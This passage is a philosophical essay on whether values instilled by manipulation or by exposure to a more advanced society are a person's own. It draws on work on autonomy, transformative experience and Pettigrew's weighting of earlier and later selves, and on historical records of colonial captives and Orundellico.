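On other relational accounts, autonomy depends on whether other people have allowed a person to develop enough self-respect and self-trust to have her own point of view. Beth would probably meet this condition, since the specialists could copy Ann's confidence along with her values. Andrea Westlund asks whether the person is ready to answer for her choices. In Westlund's example, a deferential wife does whatever her husband wants and can defend it only by citing his reasons, whereas Beth can defend her devotion with her own reasons.

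But people can give their own reasons for things that someone else made them do. Killmister retells an anecdote from Albert Moll's study of hypnosis. Moll told a hypnotised man that when he woke he should wrap a flowerpot in a cloth, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and explained that the plant had seemed cold and the sofa was near the fire. He said he had bowed because he was pleased with himself for having such a bright idea.

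Natalie Stoljar judges whether a choice is autonomous by looking at the norms behind it. Killmister imagines a woman called Meredith who decides to have breast implants after her partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. On Stoljar's view, her decision is not autonomous if it rests on a false and oppressive norm about what makes women worthy. One could ask the same about the villager if she has come to believe that people who cannot follow the town's mathematics are worth less. Killmister thinks that Stoljar's view often gives the right answer, but that it doesn't explain how holding a false or oppressive belief undermines a person's autonomy.

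### From one night to a year next door

Suppose Beth ends up with exactly Ann's values in three cases, but by a different route in each. In the first, the dean has her brain altered overnight. In the second, he takes her to lunch every week for a year and argues that serious philosophy takes a whole life. In the third, nobody tries to change her. She moves in next door to Ann, reads Ann's drafts and sees the light in Ann's study every night, and after a year her own evenings seem empty to her.

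| Test | Overnight change | A year of persuasion | A year next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Dworkin | Not hers | Depends on how far the dean shaped her thinking | Probably hers |
| Christman, original | Not hers | Hers if she approved with a clear head | Hers if she approved with a clear head |
| Christman, later | Depends on her reaction to the truth | Depends on her reaction to the truth | Probably hers |
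| Mele | Not hers | Hers if the dean worked through her judgment | Probably hers |
| Substantive independence | Not hers | Doubtful, because he is her boss | Hers unless someone has power over her wants |

Frankfurt's test gives the same result in every case, because Beth's state of mind at the end is always the same. The test therefore cannot distinguish an honest visit to the town from an operation on the villager's brain, though people who think that Beth is whoever she is now may see this as a strength.

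Christman's original test gives a different result if Beth's values change through the lunches, because she still has her old values when they begin and can object. But she gives up swimming in March, so her values have already started to change when she approves of working weekends in June. A patient manipulator could get her to approve each small step of a change she would have refused as a whole.

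For Mele, the important difference between the operation and the lunches is whether Beth's judgment is bypassed, not how quickly her values change. The dean does not bypass her judgment if he gives her arguments and she assesses them, but he may bypass it as effectively as the specialists did if he keeps her exhausted and dependent on his praise. In his 2025 paper, Mele does describe manipulation that transforms a person's values "suddenly and radically", but he is giving one set of conditions under which a person is not morally responsible for an action, so it does not follow that slower manipulation leaves her responsible.

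The year next door is more mixed, because Beth judges what she learns from Ann's drafts, but her standard for a good evening may rise without her deciding anything. She could probably lower it again by spending time away, and she cared about philosophy from the start. Either fact would keep the new value from failing Mele's test. The same is true of much that happens to the villager, who may not have decided to find her house uncomfortable but has always cared about being warm and well.

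Relational accounts can be stricter than Mele's test about the influence of living next door. The townspeople may have no authority over the villager, but they do almost everything better than anyone she grew up with. If a year beside them convinces her that her own opinion isn't worth having, she has lost some of the self-trust that these accounts require. That could count against her new preference even if they have all treated her well.

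### Everyone's first values came from somewhere

Nobody chooses their first values. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that without the influence of our culture, family and friends, we might not have had any values. If Beth's devotion is not hers because somebody else put it there, then Ann's devotion and the villager's old love of her village may not be theirs either.

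Killmister raises this point against Mele. Mele counts a capacity as bypassed if a child has not yet developed it, so ordinary upbringing bypasses many capacities. Mele replies that this is a problem only if the person cannot shed the resulting value. His example is a child whose parents describe Hell so vividly that she can never question the existence of God. But most people can't shed their respect for evidence or their love for their parents either.

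Mele's exception for values that a person's other values support does not solve the problem. Killmister imagines Julie, whose parents taught her, before she could reason about it, that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks. Julie thinks it over as an adult and agrees. But she relies on a respect for reasons that her parents also instilled in her, so her agreement does not count under Mele's test, and she would lack autonomy because she thinks critically.

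Incompatibilists, who think that we can't govern ourselves if outside causes fully determine what we do, can accept the comparison. For them, the dean's operation is just a vivid example of a problem that all such causes pose. If they are right and everything we want has such causes, no preference is anyone's own, and the villager's preferences are no different from anyone else's in this respect.

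Mele's 2025 paper suggests a better reply, although it is about moral responsibility. His strongest cases involve adults who already have long-standing values for which they are responsible. Small children have no such values, so parents who teach a child her first values are not overwriting any, whereas the dean overwrote values Beth already had. One can therefore object to what the dean did without claiming that anyone chose their own values from scratch.

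Michael McKenna argues that a child's starting values are just luck, so how she acquired them does not matter when she first becomes slightly responsible. In reply, Mele describes Mickey, a kind young boy to whom manipulators give a rascal's values overnight. It seems unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning, even though he had only a modest part in making himself kind. Mele is also strongly disinclined to give moral credit to Mike, a rascal who behaves well after manipulators give him kind values. So having better values does not seem to be enough to earn Mike credit.

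One could also judge an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to question. Teaching her to weigh evidence gives her a way to reject her parents' other lessons, while terrifying her with Hell makes those lessons harder to reject. This test is sensible for children, but it does not explain what is wrong in Beth's case, because she can reason as well as before. To explain that, one still has to appeal to the values that the dean replaced.

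None of this favours the villager's old preference over her new one. If an upbringing she did not choose makes a preference inauthentic, her old wish to stay is inauthentic too.

### When exposure changes how she thinks

Christman's and Mele's tests both rely on the person's capacity to reflect, and exposure may change that capacity. Critics of Frankfurt make a similar point about higher-order attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a manipulated person's reflective judgments may be as tainted as her other desires. The villager has spent months attending the town's mathematics class and talking to people who argue better than anyone she knew before. If she now asks whether she would reject her wish to leave on learning how it arose, she uses habits of thought that she acquired partly in the town.

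But a change in how she thinks need not be damage. Someone who learns statistics will judge medical advice differently, but few people would say that her teacher has taken away her judgment. The villager's case depends on whether she can now consider more than she could before, including reasons against moving.

One way to check is to ask her to make the case for staying. If her neighbours who want to stay recognise the case as their own, and she is moved by it but still wants to go, she has probably gained more than she has lost. If she remembers loving the village but can no longer see why anyone would, she may have lost the ability to weigh one side. The check is imperfect because some people who leave a way of life for good reasons also lose all feeling for it, and a very good teacher could train her to make the village's case fluently without being moved by it.

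## The choice to become a vampire and transformative experience

The villager can argue for staying from memory, but until she has lived in the town, she can argue for leaving only from other people's reports and her own short visits. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some choices, nobody can know beforehand what the new life would be like. Her best-known example is the choice to become a vampire.

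Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula makes a person a one-time offer to become a vampire. She has prepared for it by touring castles in Romania and talking to his followers, who think she should obviously accept. A friend who is already a vampire admits that drinking blood seemed disgusting to him at first. He says that she would have to become a vampire to understand the value of it, and that he knows her well enough to be sure she would be happy. In a version on Oxford University Press's blog, all her friends have become vampires. They used to have lives and interests much like hers, they all love being vampires, and they say they would never go back.

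Paul points out that vampires have a reputation for manipulating people, and that the bite may have distorted what vampires themselves want. The second doubt would remain even if every vampire were honest. The villager is in a similar position when former neighbours visit from the town and tell her how happy they are.

### Missing knowledge and changed values

*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes a separate definition for each of the two parts of Paul's argument. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, such as what it is like to see colour. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. A transformative experience, in Paul's strict sense, does both. Many experiences do only one. Someone who tries Vegemite for the first time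 learns what it tastes like but will probably still care about the same things.

Each part creates a problem for standard decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains. In that theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If she doesn't know what an outcome would be like, she may not be able to put a value on it. If her values will change, she has two values for the same outcome and no rule for choosing between them. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, and she also mentions emigrating.

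With enough information, the villager could in principle learn what town life is like, but that information could not settle whether she should judge it by her current values or by the ones she would acquire.

### If the town could describe or simulate its life

Many philosophers think people facing such choices know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though none of them can describe it. It seems reasonable to look. The villager might reason the same way if nearly everyone who moves to the town is glad they did.

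Sarah Moss identifies a limit to this reasoning. Suppose that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her own chance is a half. Similarly, the figure for all emigrants may not apply to a woman who has taught in the same small school for years. A superintelligent civilization could probably address this worry by studying the villager closely and forecasting her own reaction instead of quoting an average.

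Paul would still object that the villager wants to know what the life would be like for her, and that she should value it herself instead of adopting someone else's valuation. A description won't give her this, just as no description of a blue sky would be enough for someone who had never seen colour.

A simulation might succeed where descriptions fail. If the town could give the villager what felt like ten years of life there in one afternoon, she would know what it was like. But an experience that convincing might also change what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul makes a similar point in her reply to Harman. If caring for a sibling really taught Harman what parenthood is like, then the transformation happened before she became a parent. The villager's difficult choice would then be whether to enter the simulation, and she would have to make it in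 ignorance. The town could erase the afternoon from her memory before she decided, but she would then also lose what she had learned.

A shorter and less absorbing simulation would be more useful, because it could show her an ordinary day in the town without lasting long enough to change her. A civilization that can forecast and simulate well could therefore greatly reduce the problem of missing knowledge, though not eliminate it. It would not reduce the problem of changed values at all. Even if the villager learned with near certainty that after a year in the town she would dread going home, she would still have to decide how much that should count now.

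Paul advises people to decide whether they want to discover who they will become. On this view, a person can choose a transformative experience rationally and authentically because she wants that discovery. But this does not help her choose between two lives that would both transform her, and it would have given Mele's Alice a reason to take heroin. The villager also has less to discover by going if the town can forecast her future self in detail.

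### Decisions too big to calculate

Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised much of this before Paul did. In her essay *Big Decisions*, first published in 2006, she suggests that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or the largest scales of the universe. In an example from Oxford University Press (2021), a shopper facing a shelf of identical boxes of corn flakes has nothing to calculate and just picks one. At the other extreme are irreversible decisions that transform the person who makes them. She would normally choose by consulting her values, but in these decisions she is also choosing what her values will be.

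Ullmann-Margalit's earlier essay *Opting* contrasts opting with converting and drifting. A person opts when she makes a big decision knowing that it is one. She drifts when she arrives at the same place by steps that each look ordinary. The villager opts if she applies for a permanent place in the town. She drifts if she goes to the mathematics class, stays overnight when it finishes late, starts the monthly treatment, and then lets the garden go, perhaps without ever asking herself whether she wants to become a townswoman.

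Ullmann-Margalit doubts that anyone can make a big decision rationally, in the sense of working out the best option, but she thinks people can make one reasonably. A couple who are unsure about marriage can live together first, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves them a way out. The villager could take a room in the town for a year while a neighbour looks after her seed stock. Easing into a new life this way is sensible, but it also makes it easier to drift into it. She would do well to set dates in advance for deciding whether to continue, and to make sure she can still go home on each of them.

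Agnes Callard is more hopeful about gradual change, because she thinks people can aspire to values they only dimly grasp. Someone who wants to appreciate wine starts tasting it before she can tell what there is to appreciate, and she can reasonably act on this half-formed idea of something good. The villager first went to the mathematics class out of politeness, so she was not aspiring to anything then. But if she kept going because she wanted to see what the other students saw in it, her new love of the subject is partly her own work. Callard's account is less helpful for changes that nobody aspires to, such as the villager coming to find her own house uncomfortable.

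### Being glad afterwards

A natural way to settle the matter is to ask whether the villager would be glad afterwards. Policymakers use a similar test for nudges. Sunstein (2024) writes that he and Richard Thaler want nudges to make "choosers better off, as judged by themselves". He acknowledges some ambiguity in this, including whether to use people's judgments from before the nudge.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets the test for a nudge as whether the person would later approve of it, given full information, plenty of time and no lapses of reasoning. This test works well for a cafeteria that lists its healthy dishes first, but badly when the government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He bonds with the child and is delighted that the government intervened, so the nudge passes, but only because it changed the values by which he judges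 it.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for transformative choices, because people might be happy whatever they choose. The villager could be glad in ten years that she left, or equally glad that she stayed. Paul and Sunstein suggest that some standard of welfare might decide between the two lives, though they see serious questions about whether they can be measured on one scale.

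Harman has examined a first-person version of the same reasoning, "I'll be glad I did it". This is a good reason to leave the sofa for a run on a winter night, but a bad one in a case that Pettigrew adapts from her. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She should wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has, not wish for a different one, and be glad she didn't wait.

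Pettigrew shows that a person's approval both before and after the change is not enough either. Suppose someone rates a childless life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. If he adopts a child, everything will seem worse to him, and he will rate the childless life at 8 and parenthood at 12. He prefers parenthood before and after, yet adopting takes him from a life he would have rated at 120 to one he rates at 12. This could easily happen to an emigrant. If the villager picks up the town's standards and compares herself with neighbours who think far better than she does, she may be less satisfied with everything and still not want to go back.

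People tend to approve of choices they have already made, so later approval is weak evidence that a choice was good, and regret would be stronger evidence that it was bad.

### Contented copies

The philosopher Nicholas Agar develops the objection further in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), in which he argues against enhancing human abilities far beyond their present range. He draws on the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien pods replace people with duplicates while they sleep. The duplicates have the memories of the people they replaced, are content, and recommend the change to anyone who is still human, but few viewers take this as a reason to be replaced.

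An obvious reply is that the pods kill their victims, whereas the villager would survive the move. Paul herself says that a transformed person is strictly speaking the same person. But the villager may care about more than surviving in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will cause him to lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. Chan suggests that such a person continues to exist but loses his practical identity, which is the one that matters for self-interest. If so, the later man's happiness does not benefit the young socialist, even if the later man says it does.

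Not every change of taste goes so deep. In the psychological studies the encyclopedia cites, people treat moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. The duplicates in the film remember the people their originals loved but no longer love them. Coming to enjoy mathematics and warm rooms would not make the villager much like a duplicate. She would be more like one if she stopped caring what happens to her old pupils, and in that case her contentment should not reassure anyone who knew her.

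Nick Bostrom makes the opposite case in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional range, far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. He asks the reader to imagine becoming one gradually, with better health first, then a sharper mind and a deeper enjoyment of music and other people. He argues that such a life could be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for existing people. They can remain the same people if the change is gradual and they keep their memories and much of what they care about.

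In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's account of value. Something is a value for a person if, fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible, she would want to want it. The goods of a posthuman life might therefore already be values for the villager, although she cannot yet appreciate them. So Bostrom can reply to Agar that a later judgment deserves weight when the person making it has become better able to judge. The film's duplicates, who feel less than the people they replaced, have not improved in this way.

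The comparison with growing up is persuasive up to a point. A nine-year-old cannot see why adults enjoy long conversations over dinner, and few adults regret having changed their minds. But a nine-year-old has few settled commitments to lose, whereas the villager has had thirty years to form hers. It is also unclear whether one person could fully know both lives. After enough time in the town, the villager might understand its mathematics but hear the village choir only as flat. People who have lived in two societies come closer to knowing both, but they too compare them using the values they have at the time.

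### Weighing earlier and later selves

If neither the earlier nor the later view is decisive, perhaps both should count. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops this idea with the example of Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. Conservation suits her present values better, but police work would probably teach her to value conformity, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Pettigrew thinks someone in her position should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves and take a weighted average of their ratings.

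Suppose that before exposure the villager rates home at 8 and the new life at 5. Afterwards she would rate home at 2 and the new life at 9. Let *w* be the weight she gives to the later view, between 0 and 1, so that the earlier view gets 1 − *w*. The combined scores are:

- leaving: 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*
- staying: 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 8 − 6*w*

Leaving wins when 5 + 4*w* is greater than 8 − 6*w*, which means when *w* is greater than 0.3.

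This assumes that her ratings will shift even if she stays. That is plausible if seeing the town is enough to change them, since she can see it from the hill. But in Pettigrew's parenthood examples, a person who turns down the new life keeps his old values. If the villager's ratings would shift only after she moved, staying scores 8 whatever *w* is, and leaving scores higher only when *w* is greater than 0.75.

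| Weight on the later view | Leaving | Staying, if her ratings shift anyway | Staying, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 8 |

With equal weights, she should leave if she has been exposed to the town and stay if she hasn't. Exposure lowers the threshold for leaving from 0.75 to 0.3 by making home seem worse to her. That is a real reason to go, because leaving would spare her forty years of unhappiness at home. But it also means that someone else could strengthen the case for leaving by spoiling the village for her, without improving the town.

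The four ratings don't determine *w*. In Pettigrew's view, a person must give some weight to each of her selves unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices she benefits from, or to future selves who will bear most of the consequences. She is allowed, but not required, to give less weight to a future self in whom she does not recognise herself. The villager's later selves would live with the decision for decades, which supports a high *w*. If the townswoman she would become seems alien to her, she may choose a low one. The values she may choose include some above and some below each threshold.

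The ratings are also less reliable than they look, because someone who has moved may use the numbers differently. If a point on the villager's later scale is worth only half a point on her earlier one, the first threshold rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, and in the second case leaving is never the better choice. Pettigrew has a method for matching the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its success as an open question. Longer lives are a further difficulty, because Pettigrew makes the weights add up to one, which he notes is harmless only when every possible history contains the same number of selves. The villager's case doesn't meet that condition, since the town can cure her lungs and she would have more future selves if she left.

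Very strong later enthusiasm can also outweigh everything else. Pettigrew returns to the man whom the government nudges into adopting, and supposes that he now rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 as a father. If the later view gets a quarter of the weight, parenthood scores 38 against 12 for childlessness, and Pettigrew accepts that the nudge could be legitimate after all. Any weight above one thirtieth would be enough here. A civilization that could make its converts ecstatic would therefore win over almost anyone who gave some weight to her later preferences, which is the kind of result that Agar uses his example to warn against.

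Paul has a more basic objection, that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance, when the problem was how to see them as herself. That seems fair, but the villager still has to decide how much her later opinion matters, since ignoring it amounts to setting *w* at zero.

### Good from one time and bad from another

Averaging can hide the possibility that the answer depends on when one asks. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. Suppose the council had walled the village off, and a woman who grew up there had adapted to village life. At seventy, with her garden and her grandchildren around her, she may be better off in the village than she would now be in the town. It may also be true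 that she would have done better to move to the town at twenty and become someone who loved living there. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended theories of wellbeing.

Conversely, once the villager has adapted to the town, it may be the best place for her even if she was wrong to leave the village.

### Who sets the weight

Pettigrew admits that people often have not set their weights when they face a decision, which leaves room for influence. He cites experiments by Carney and Banaji in which people with no strong prior preference tended to choose whichever option they met first. A villager who has never thought about how much her future opinion should count may be easily swayed by the order in which a guide shows her things.

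Under Ruth Chang's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the villager could settle the question by committing herself. Chang thinks that when a person's reasons leave a choice open, she can give one of them extra weight by an act of will, and so make herself someone for whom the option it supports is rational. That weight would be the villager's own in a fairly strong sense. But Beth could commit herself just as firmly to the values her dean imposed, so commitment doesn't make values a person's own regardless of how she acquired them.

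Farbod Akhlaghi thinks that other people have a moral duty not to interfere when someone shapes herself through choices of this kind. Taken strictly, that duty might forbid the villager's sister from telling her how much she would be missed. Paul's ideal of authenticity, that people should discover and live by their own values, can encourage the same suspicion of outside influence, and in its crudest form it amounts to advice never to change. But a change prompted by someone else can be as good as one that begins within, so it makes more sense to judge an influence by what it does to her. If her sister tells her something true about what she would lose, she has more to weigh. If a guide arranges the tour so that she never thinks to ask how she will feel about the village in ten years, the guide is setting *w* for her.

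## People who lived in both colonial and indigenous societies

The villager would not need to weigh her earlier view against her later one if people who had lived both lives agreed on which was better. The nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. He used the same test to compare whole manners of living, so one could apply it to life in the village and the town.

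Mill's test requires judges who know both pleasures well, are equally able to enjoy them, and don't base their preference on a feeling of moral obligation. He also suspected that people who give up a higher pleasure for a lower one have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher. That may be true of some people, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss any judge who prefers the lower pleasure. The test is informative only if we can tell whether a judge is competent without relying on which pleasure she prefers.

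Many people in colonial North America were possible judges of the two ways of life. European colonists and Native peoples lived near each other for generations, and the colonists had far more manufactured goods. Some people from each group spent years living with the other.

### Franklin's claim

Benjamin Franklin thought that people who had lived in both colonial and Native societies overwhelmingly preferred Native life. In *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to Peter Collinson* (1753), he writes that a Native child raised by colonists, and used to their language and customs, will stay with his relatives for good after one ramble with them. He says that colonists captured young by Native people also choose Native life. Their friends ransom them and treat them tenderly, but they soon grow disgusted with the work and worry of colonial life and escape to the woods. Franklin had heard of one man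 who came home to a good estate, found that it took some trouble to keep, and gave it to his younger brother, keeping only a gun and a coat for himself.

If only Native children went back to indigenous life, their birth might explain it. Since ransomed colonists go back too, Franklin concludes that the life appeals to people in general. But his colonists were captured young, so they may have preferred the life they grew up in. The Native children are better evidence because they left the life they grew up in, but Franklin gives no names or numbers for them. In *Crossing the Cultural Divide*, however, the historians Vaughan and Richter quote a 1643 tract in which Massachusetts clergymen claimed that Native children in English homes loved their hosts and could not bear to return to their own people.

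Both sides had a case to make. The clergymen were promoting their missionary work, and Franklin was writing about poor relief. He suspected that England's poor laws made labourers idle, and cited the appeal of Native life as evidence that people everywhere avoid work if they can.

### Counting the captives

Franklin's view became the standard one. In *The White Indians of Colonial America*, Axtell (1975) asks why so many captives preferred to stay, and stresses how well their captors treated them. Native war parties shared scarce food equally with captives on the trail and gave the children moccasins. Vaughan and Richter object that Axtell explains the pattern without first testing whether it existed. They examined records of 1,641 captivities of New Englanders between 1675 and 1763. Two antiquarians, C. Alice Baker and Emma Lewis Coleman, had collected most of these records.

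At least 754 of the captives got home, at least 194 died, and 361 disappeared from the records. Another 229 definitely refused to return, but most of them settled among the French in Canada, who had bought or taken many captives from their Native allies. Only 24 certainly stayed with Native communities, and another 28 may have done so. Even if all 52 stayed, they would be about 3 percent of the captives.

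That percentage is too low for Mill's purposes, because many of the 1,641 captives hardly saw Native life. Among captives known to have spent the last part of their captivity in Native hands, about 6 percent certainly stayed, or about 13 percent if the uncertain cases are included. Among those who ended up with the French, outside prison, about 45 percent stayed. Neither society came close to winning over almost all the people who tried it. French society, the more popular of the two, was also more like home, with European houses, food and beds.

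Axtell estimated that 15 percent of captives from the years 1689 to 1713 became "full-fledged Indians". He had found that about 25 percent stayed with the French, and he took three fifths of that figure because a 1705 report showed the French holding five prisoners for every three in Native hands. This assumes that captives were equally likely to stay in either place. Vaughan and Richter later traced 601 captives from the same years and found at most 33, or 5.5 percent, who stayed with Native communities. Their count is the better evidence, though it covers only New England, and Franklin was writing from Pennsylvania.

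Vaughan and Richter also found that more Native people adopted English ways than Franklin allowed. By their rough estimate, about 500 Native people in New England, most of them full church members or preachers, had done so almost wholly by 1763. Comparing the 500 with the 52 does not show that English life was more attractive, because the two groups came from populations of different sizes and Vaughan and Richter used different evidence for each. Many of the converts had also lived through epidemics, military defeat and the loss of land, so they were not comparing English life with Native life as it had been before the colonists came.

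### Who stayed

Age and sex strongly affected whether a captive went home. The figures below combine captives who stayed with the French and those who stayed with Native communities.

| Captives | Share who definitely refused to return |
|---|---|
| All males | 9% |
| All females | 31% |
| Children aged 2 to 6 | About 18% |
| Boys aged 7 to 15 | Under 30% |
| Girls aged 7 to 15 | Almost 54% |
| Adults aged 16 and over | Under 4% |

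Neither the adult captives, who almost never stayed, nor a girl of eight who did was quite the judge Mill had in mind. The adults knew colonial life thoroughly, but many saw indigenous life only as frightened prisoners for a few months. The girl came to know her new society well, but she had known New England only as a child. Eunice Williams was seven when a raiding party took her from Deerfield, Massachusetts, in 1704. She forgot her English, married a Native man and died among his people at ninety. By then she could hardly have compared the two lives. Vaughan and Richter count the loss of English as evidence that a captive had chosen to remain. That is reasonable for a historian but awkward for Mill, because the same fact suggests that the captive was no longer competent to judge.

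Marriage raises a similar difficulty. A captive with a husband and children in Canada was choosing between them and the family she had been taken from, as well as between two societies.

A long captivity was not enough to make everyone stay. At least 231 captives were held for more than two years and are not among the 229 who definitely refused to return, though some of the 231 died and others spent part of that time in prison. The length of captivity is unknown for over 40 percent of captives, and Vaughan and Richter do not compare the fates of people held for different lengths of time, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a longer stay made a captive more likely to remain.

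Diplomacy seems to have mattered as well. In the first two wars between England and France, about a fifth of captives definitely refused to go home. In the third, in the 1740s, only four or five seem to have stayed. Life in Canada had probably not become less appealing within a generation. Vaughan and Richter's explanation is that negotiations over prisoners had dragged on in the earlier wars, whereas after a treaty in 1748 both governments ordered their governors to hand prisoners over. Captives who might have settled down if they had waited longer went home instead.

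Some captives seem to have changed their minds in both directions. Vaughan and Richter count 38 who lived willingly with the French or a Native community for a time and then went home by choice, and another 12 who went home only because somebody forced them to. The 38 are perhaps the closest match in these records to Mill's judges, and they chose the colonies, but they are a small and unusual group.

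### Captors, neighbours and ministers

Hardly any of the captives had chosen to try the other life. The Library of Congress' *Attack on Deerfield* mentions Mary Jemison, whom French soldiers and Shawnee warriors carried off in 1758 after killing her parents. A Seneca family adopted her, and she refused to return to colonial society. She married, became one of the largest tribal landowners and lived to ninety. Her long contentment is a case of later endorsement, so it has all the weaknesses shown by the vampire example. She also differs from Enoch's kidnapped pianist, whose love of music did not depend on the injustice of the kidnapping. Jemison's captors had killed her parents, the people she would most have wanted to go home to, so an injustice had already made her old life worse by the time she compared it with the new one.

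Captives who did go home had strong reasons to say they had hated their time away. In 1642 Connecticut prescribed three years in the workhouse for colonists who went to live with Native people, and ministers warned that God would punish New England for living like heathens. Mill wanted judges whose preference owed nothing to moral obligation, but a Puritan captive who felt drawn to Native life would have thought the attraction a sin.

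In January 1676, during a war between the colonists and several Native nations, English forces captured a colonist named Joshua Tift. According to Puritan sources, he had run away to the Wampanoags years before, renounced his religion, married a Native woman and become an adviser to their leader. Tift said he was a farmer whom Native fighters had captured the previous year and spared in exchange for lifelong servitude. The English hanged and quartered him within the week. Nobody can now know which way of life he preferred. He was on trial for his life, so he could not have admitted to preferring the Wampanoags' way of life.

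Native people faced pressure from their own neighbours not to join the colonists. Sagamore John, a Massachusett leader, admired English dress and manners, but threats and ridicule kept him from moving in with the colonists. English clergymen reported that he regretted not moving when he was on his deathbed, but their account may be biased because they would have welcomed such regret.

How well each society treated newcomers may matter most. Vaughan and Richter agree with Axtell that Native communities welcomed outsiders into their families. Many communities went to war partly to take captives for grieving relatives, and a family might give an adopted captive the name and role of the person it had lost. New Englanders asked Native converts to give up their past and then refused to accept them. In 1767 residents of Middletown, Connecticut, objected to missionary work, saying they could never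 respect an Indian, Christian or not, enough to eat at the same table.

Mill's test assumes that a way of life is the same for everyone who takes it up. But an adopted colonist could have something close to a full Native life, while Native converts could not have the life of an English colonist, whatever they did. The villager should therefore find out how the townspeople treat former villagers, and she may learn little about that from open days.

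### Orundellico

Most of the captives crossed between societies once or twice. Orundellico, a Yahgan boy from the southern part of Tierra del Fuego, went back and forth, and several observers wrote down what they saw. After someone stole a boat from HMS *Beagle* in 1830, her captain, Robert FitzRoy, took him hostage. The crew named him Jemmy Button, after a mother-of-pearl button that FitzRoy had given to a man in the boy's canoe. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Orundellico (Jemmy Button)*, he was fourteen, and neither he nor his mother thought he was going further than a nearby island. (The *Dictionary of Falklands Biography* puts his birth at about 1818, which would make him about twelve.)

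FitzRoy took Orundellico to England with three other hostages, one of whom died. Orundellico went to school near London, met the king and queen, and came to love fine clothes and boots. Charles Darwin was on board when the *Beagle* carried the three survivors home. Cambridge University Library's *The repatriation of three Yahgans* quotes Darwin's view that three years had turned them into "complete & voluntary Europeans", at least in their habits. The word "voluntary" is odd because FitzRoy had seized them, and Darwin seems to have inferred what they wanted from how they dressed and behaved.

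When the *Beagle* returned the following year, Darwin hardly recognised Jemmy Button, who was thin and almost naked. Button had married, and he had brought presents for the crew and for his old schoolmaster. He still used his knife and fork correctly at the captain's table. He turned down an offer to return to England, and Darwin told his sister that Button was very happy where he was.

Jemmy Button's refusal to return to England deserves some weight, because he remembered England fondly and could have gone. But he was not a fully competent judge, since he had known England only as a schoolboy whom other people fed and clothed. Going back would also have meant leaving his family again, and his father had died during his first absence. He might have answered differently if the *Beagle* had returned a week after leaving him, when he could barely speak his own language. The two other hostages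 soon robbed him and left him and his mother naked, so he once had good reason to regret coming home.

His later life suggests that his habits depended on where he was living. When missionaries found him in 1855, he still spoke English, and he asked for clothes before taking tea with an Englishwoman. Three years later he spent five months at their station in the Falkland Islands and came home in European dress, which he gave up again within a year. He may never have had a settled preference between the two lives, or he may equally have dressed to suit the company and the weather, as most people do.

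He was more consistent about keeping families together. He refused to let the missionaries take his young son, or any other boys, to their station without their parents. He went himself only after the mission changed its rules so that whole families could come. The Darwin Correspondence Project does not give his reasons, but strangers had taken him from his mother as a boy, and he may well have objected to separation more than to anything specifically English. If so, his refusal to return to England in 1834 is weaker evidence about life there than it seems. It may also matter a good deal whether the people in the town invite the villager alone or with everyone she loves.

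### Wanting some of it

These cases count against the assumption that people who see a technically richer society will reliably want to join it, though they do not establish that Native life was better or that the captives who went home chose well. Franklin remarked that Native visitors often saw and understood the advantages of colonial arts and sciences but had no wish to live that way. He exaggerated when he said that none ever did. But most people who knew something of both societies did not move to the richer one, and Orundellico declined a free passage.

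The villager's town might still draw in nearly everyone, because it cures diseases and lets people work when they feel like it, which no colony could offer. Colonial society was richer in tools and books, but it was not clearly superior in the sense used here, since it offered no more ease than Native life, and perhaps less. Franklin thought that Native people could supply almost all their wants with very little labour, while colonists had endless artificial wants and worked hard to satisfy them. The historical cases are a better guide to what people do when a society offers more power and goods along with harder work and low status.

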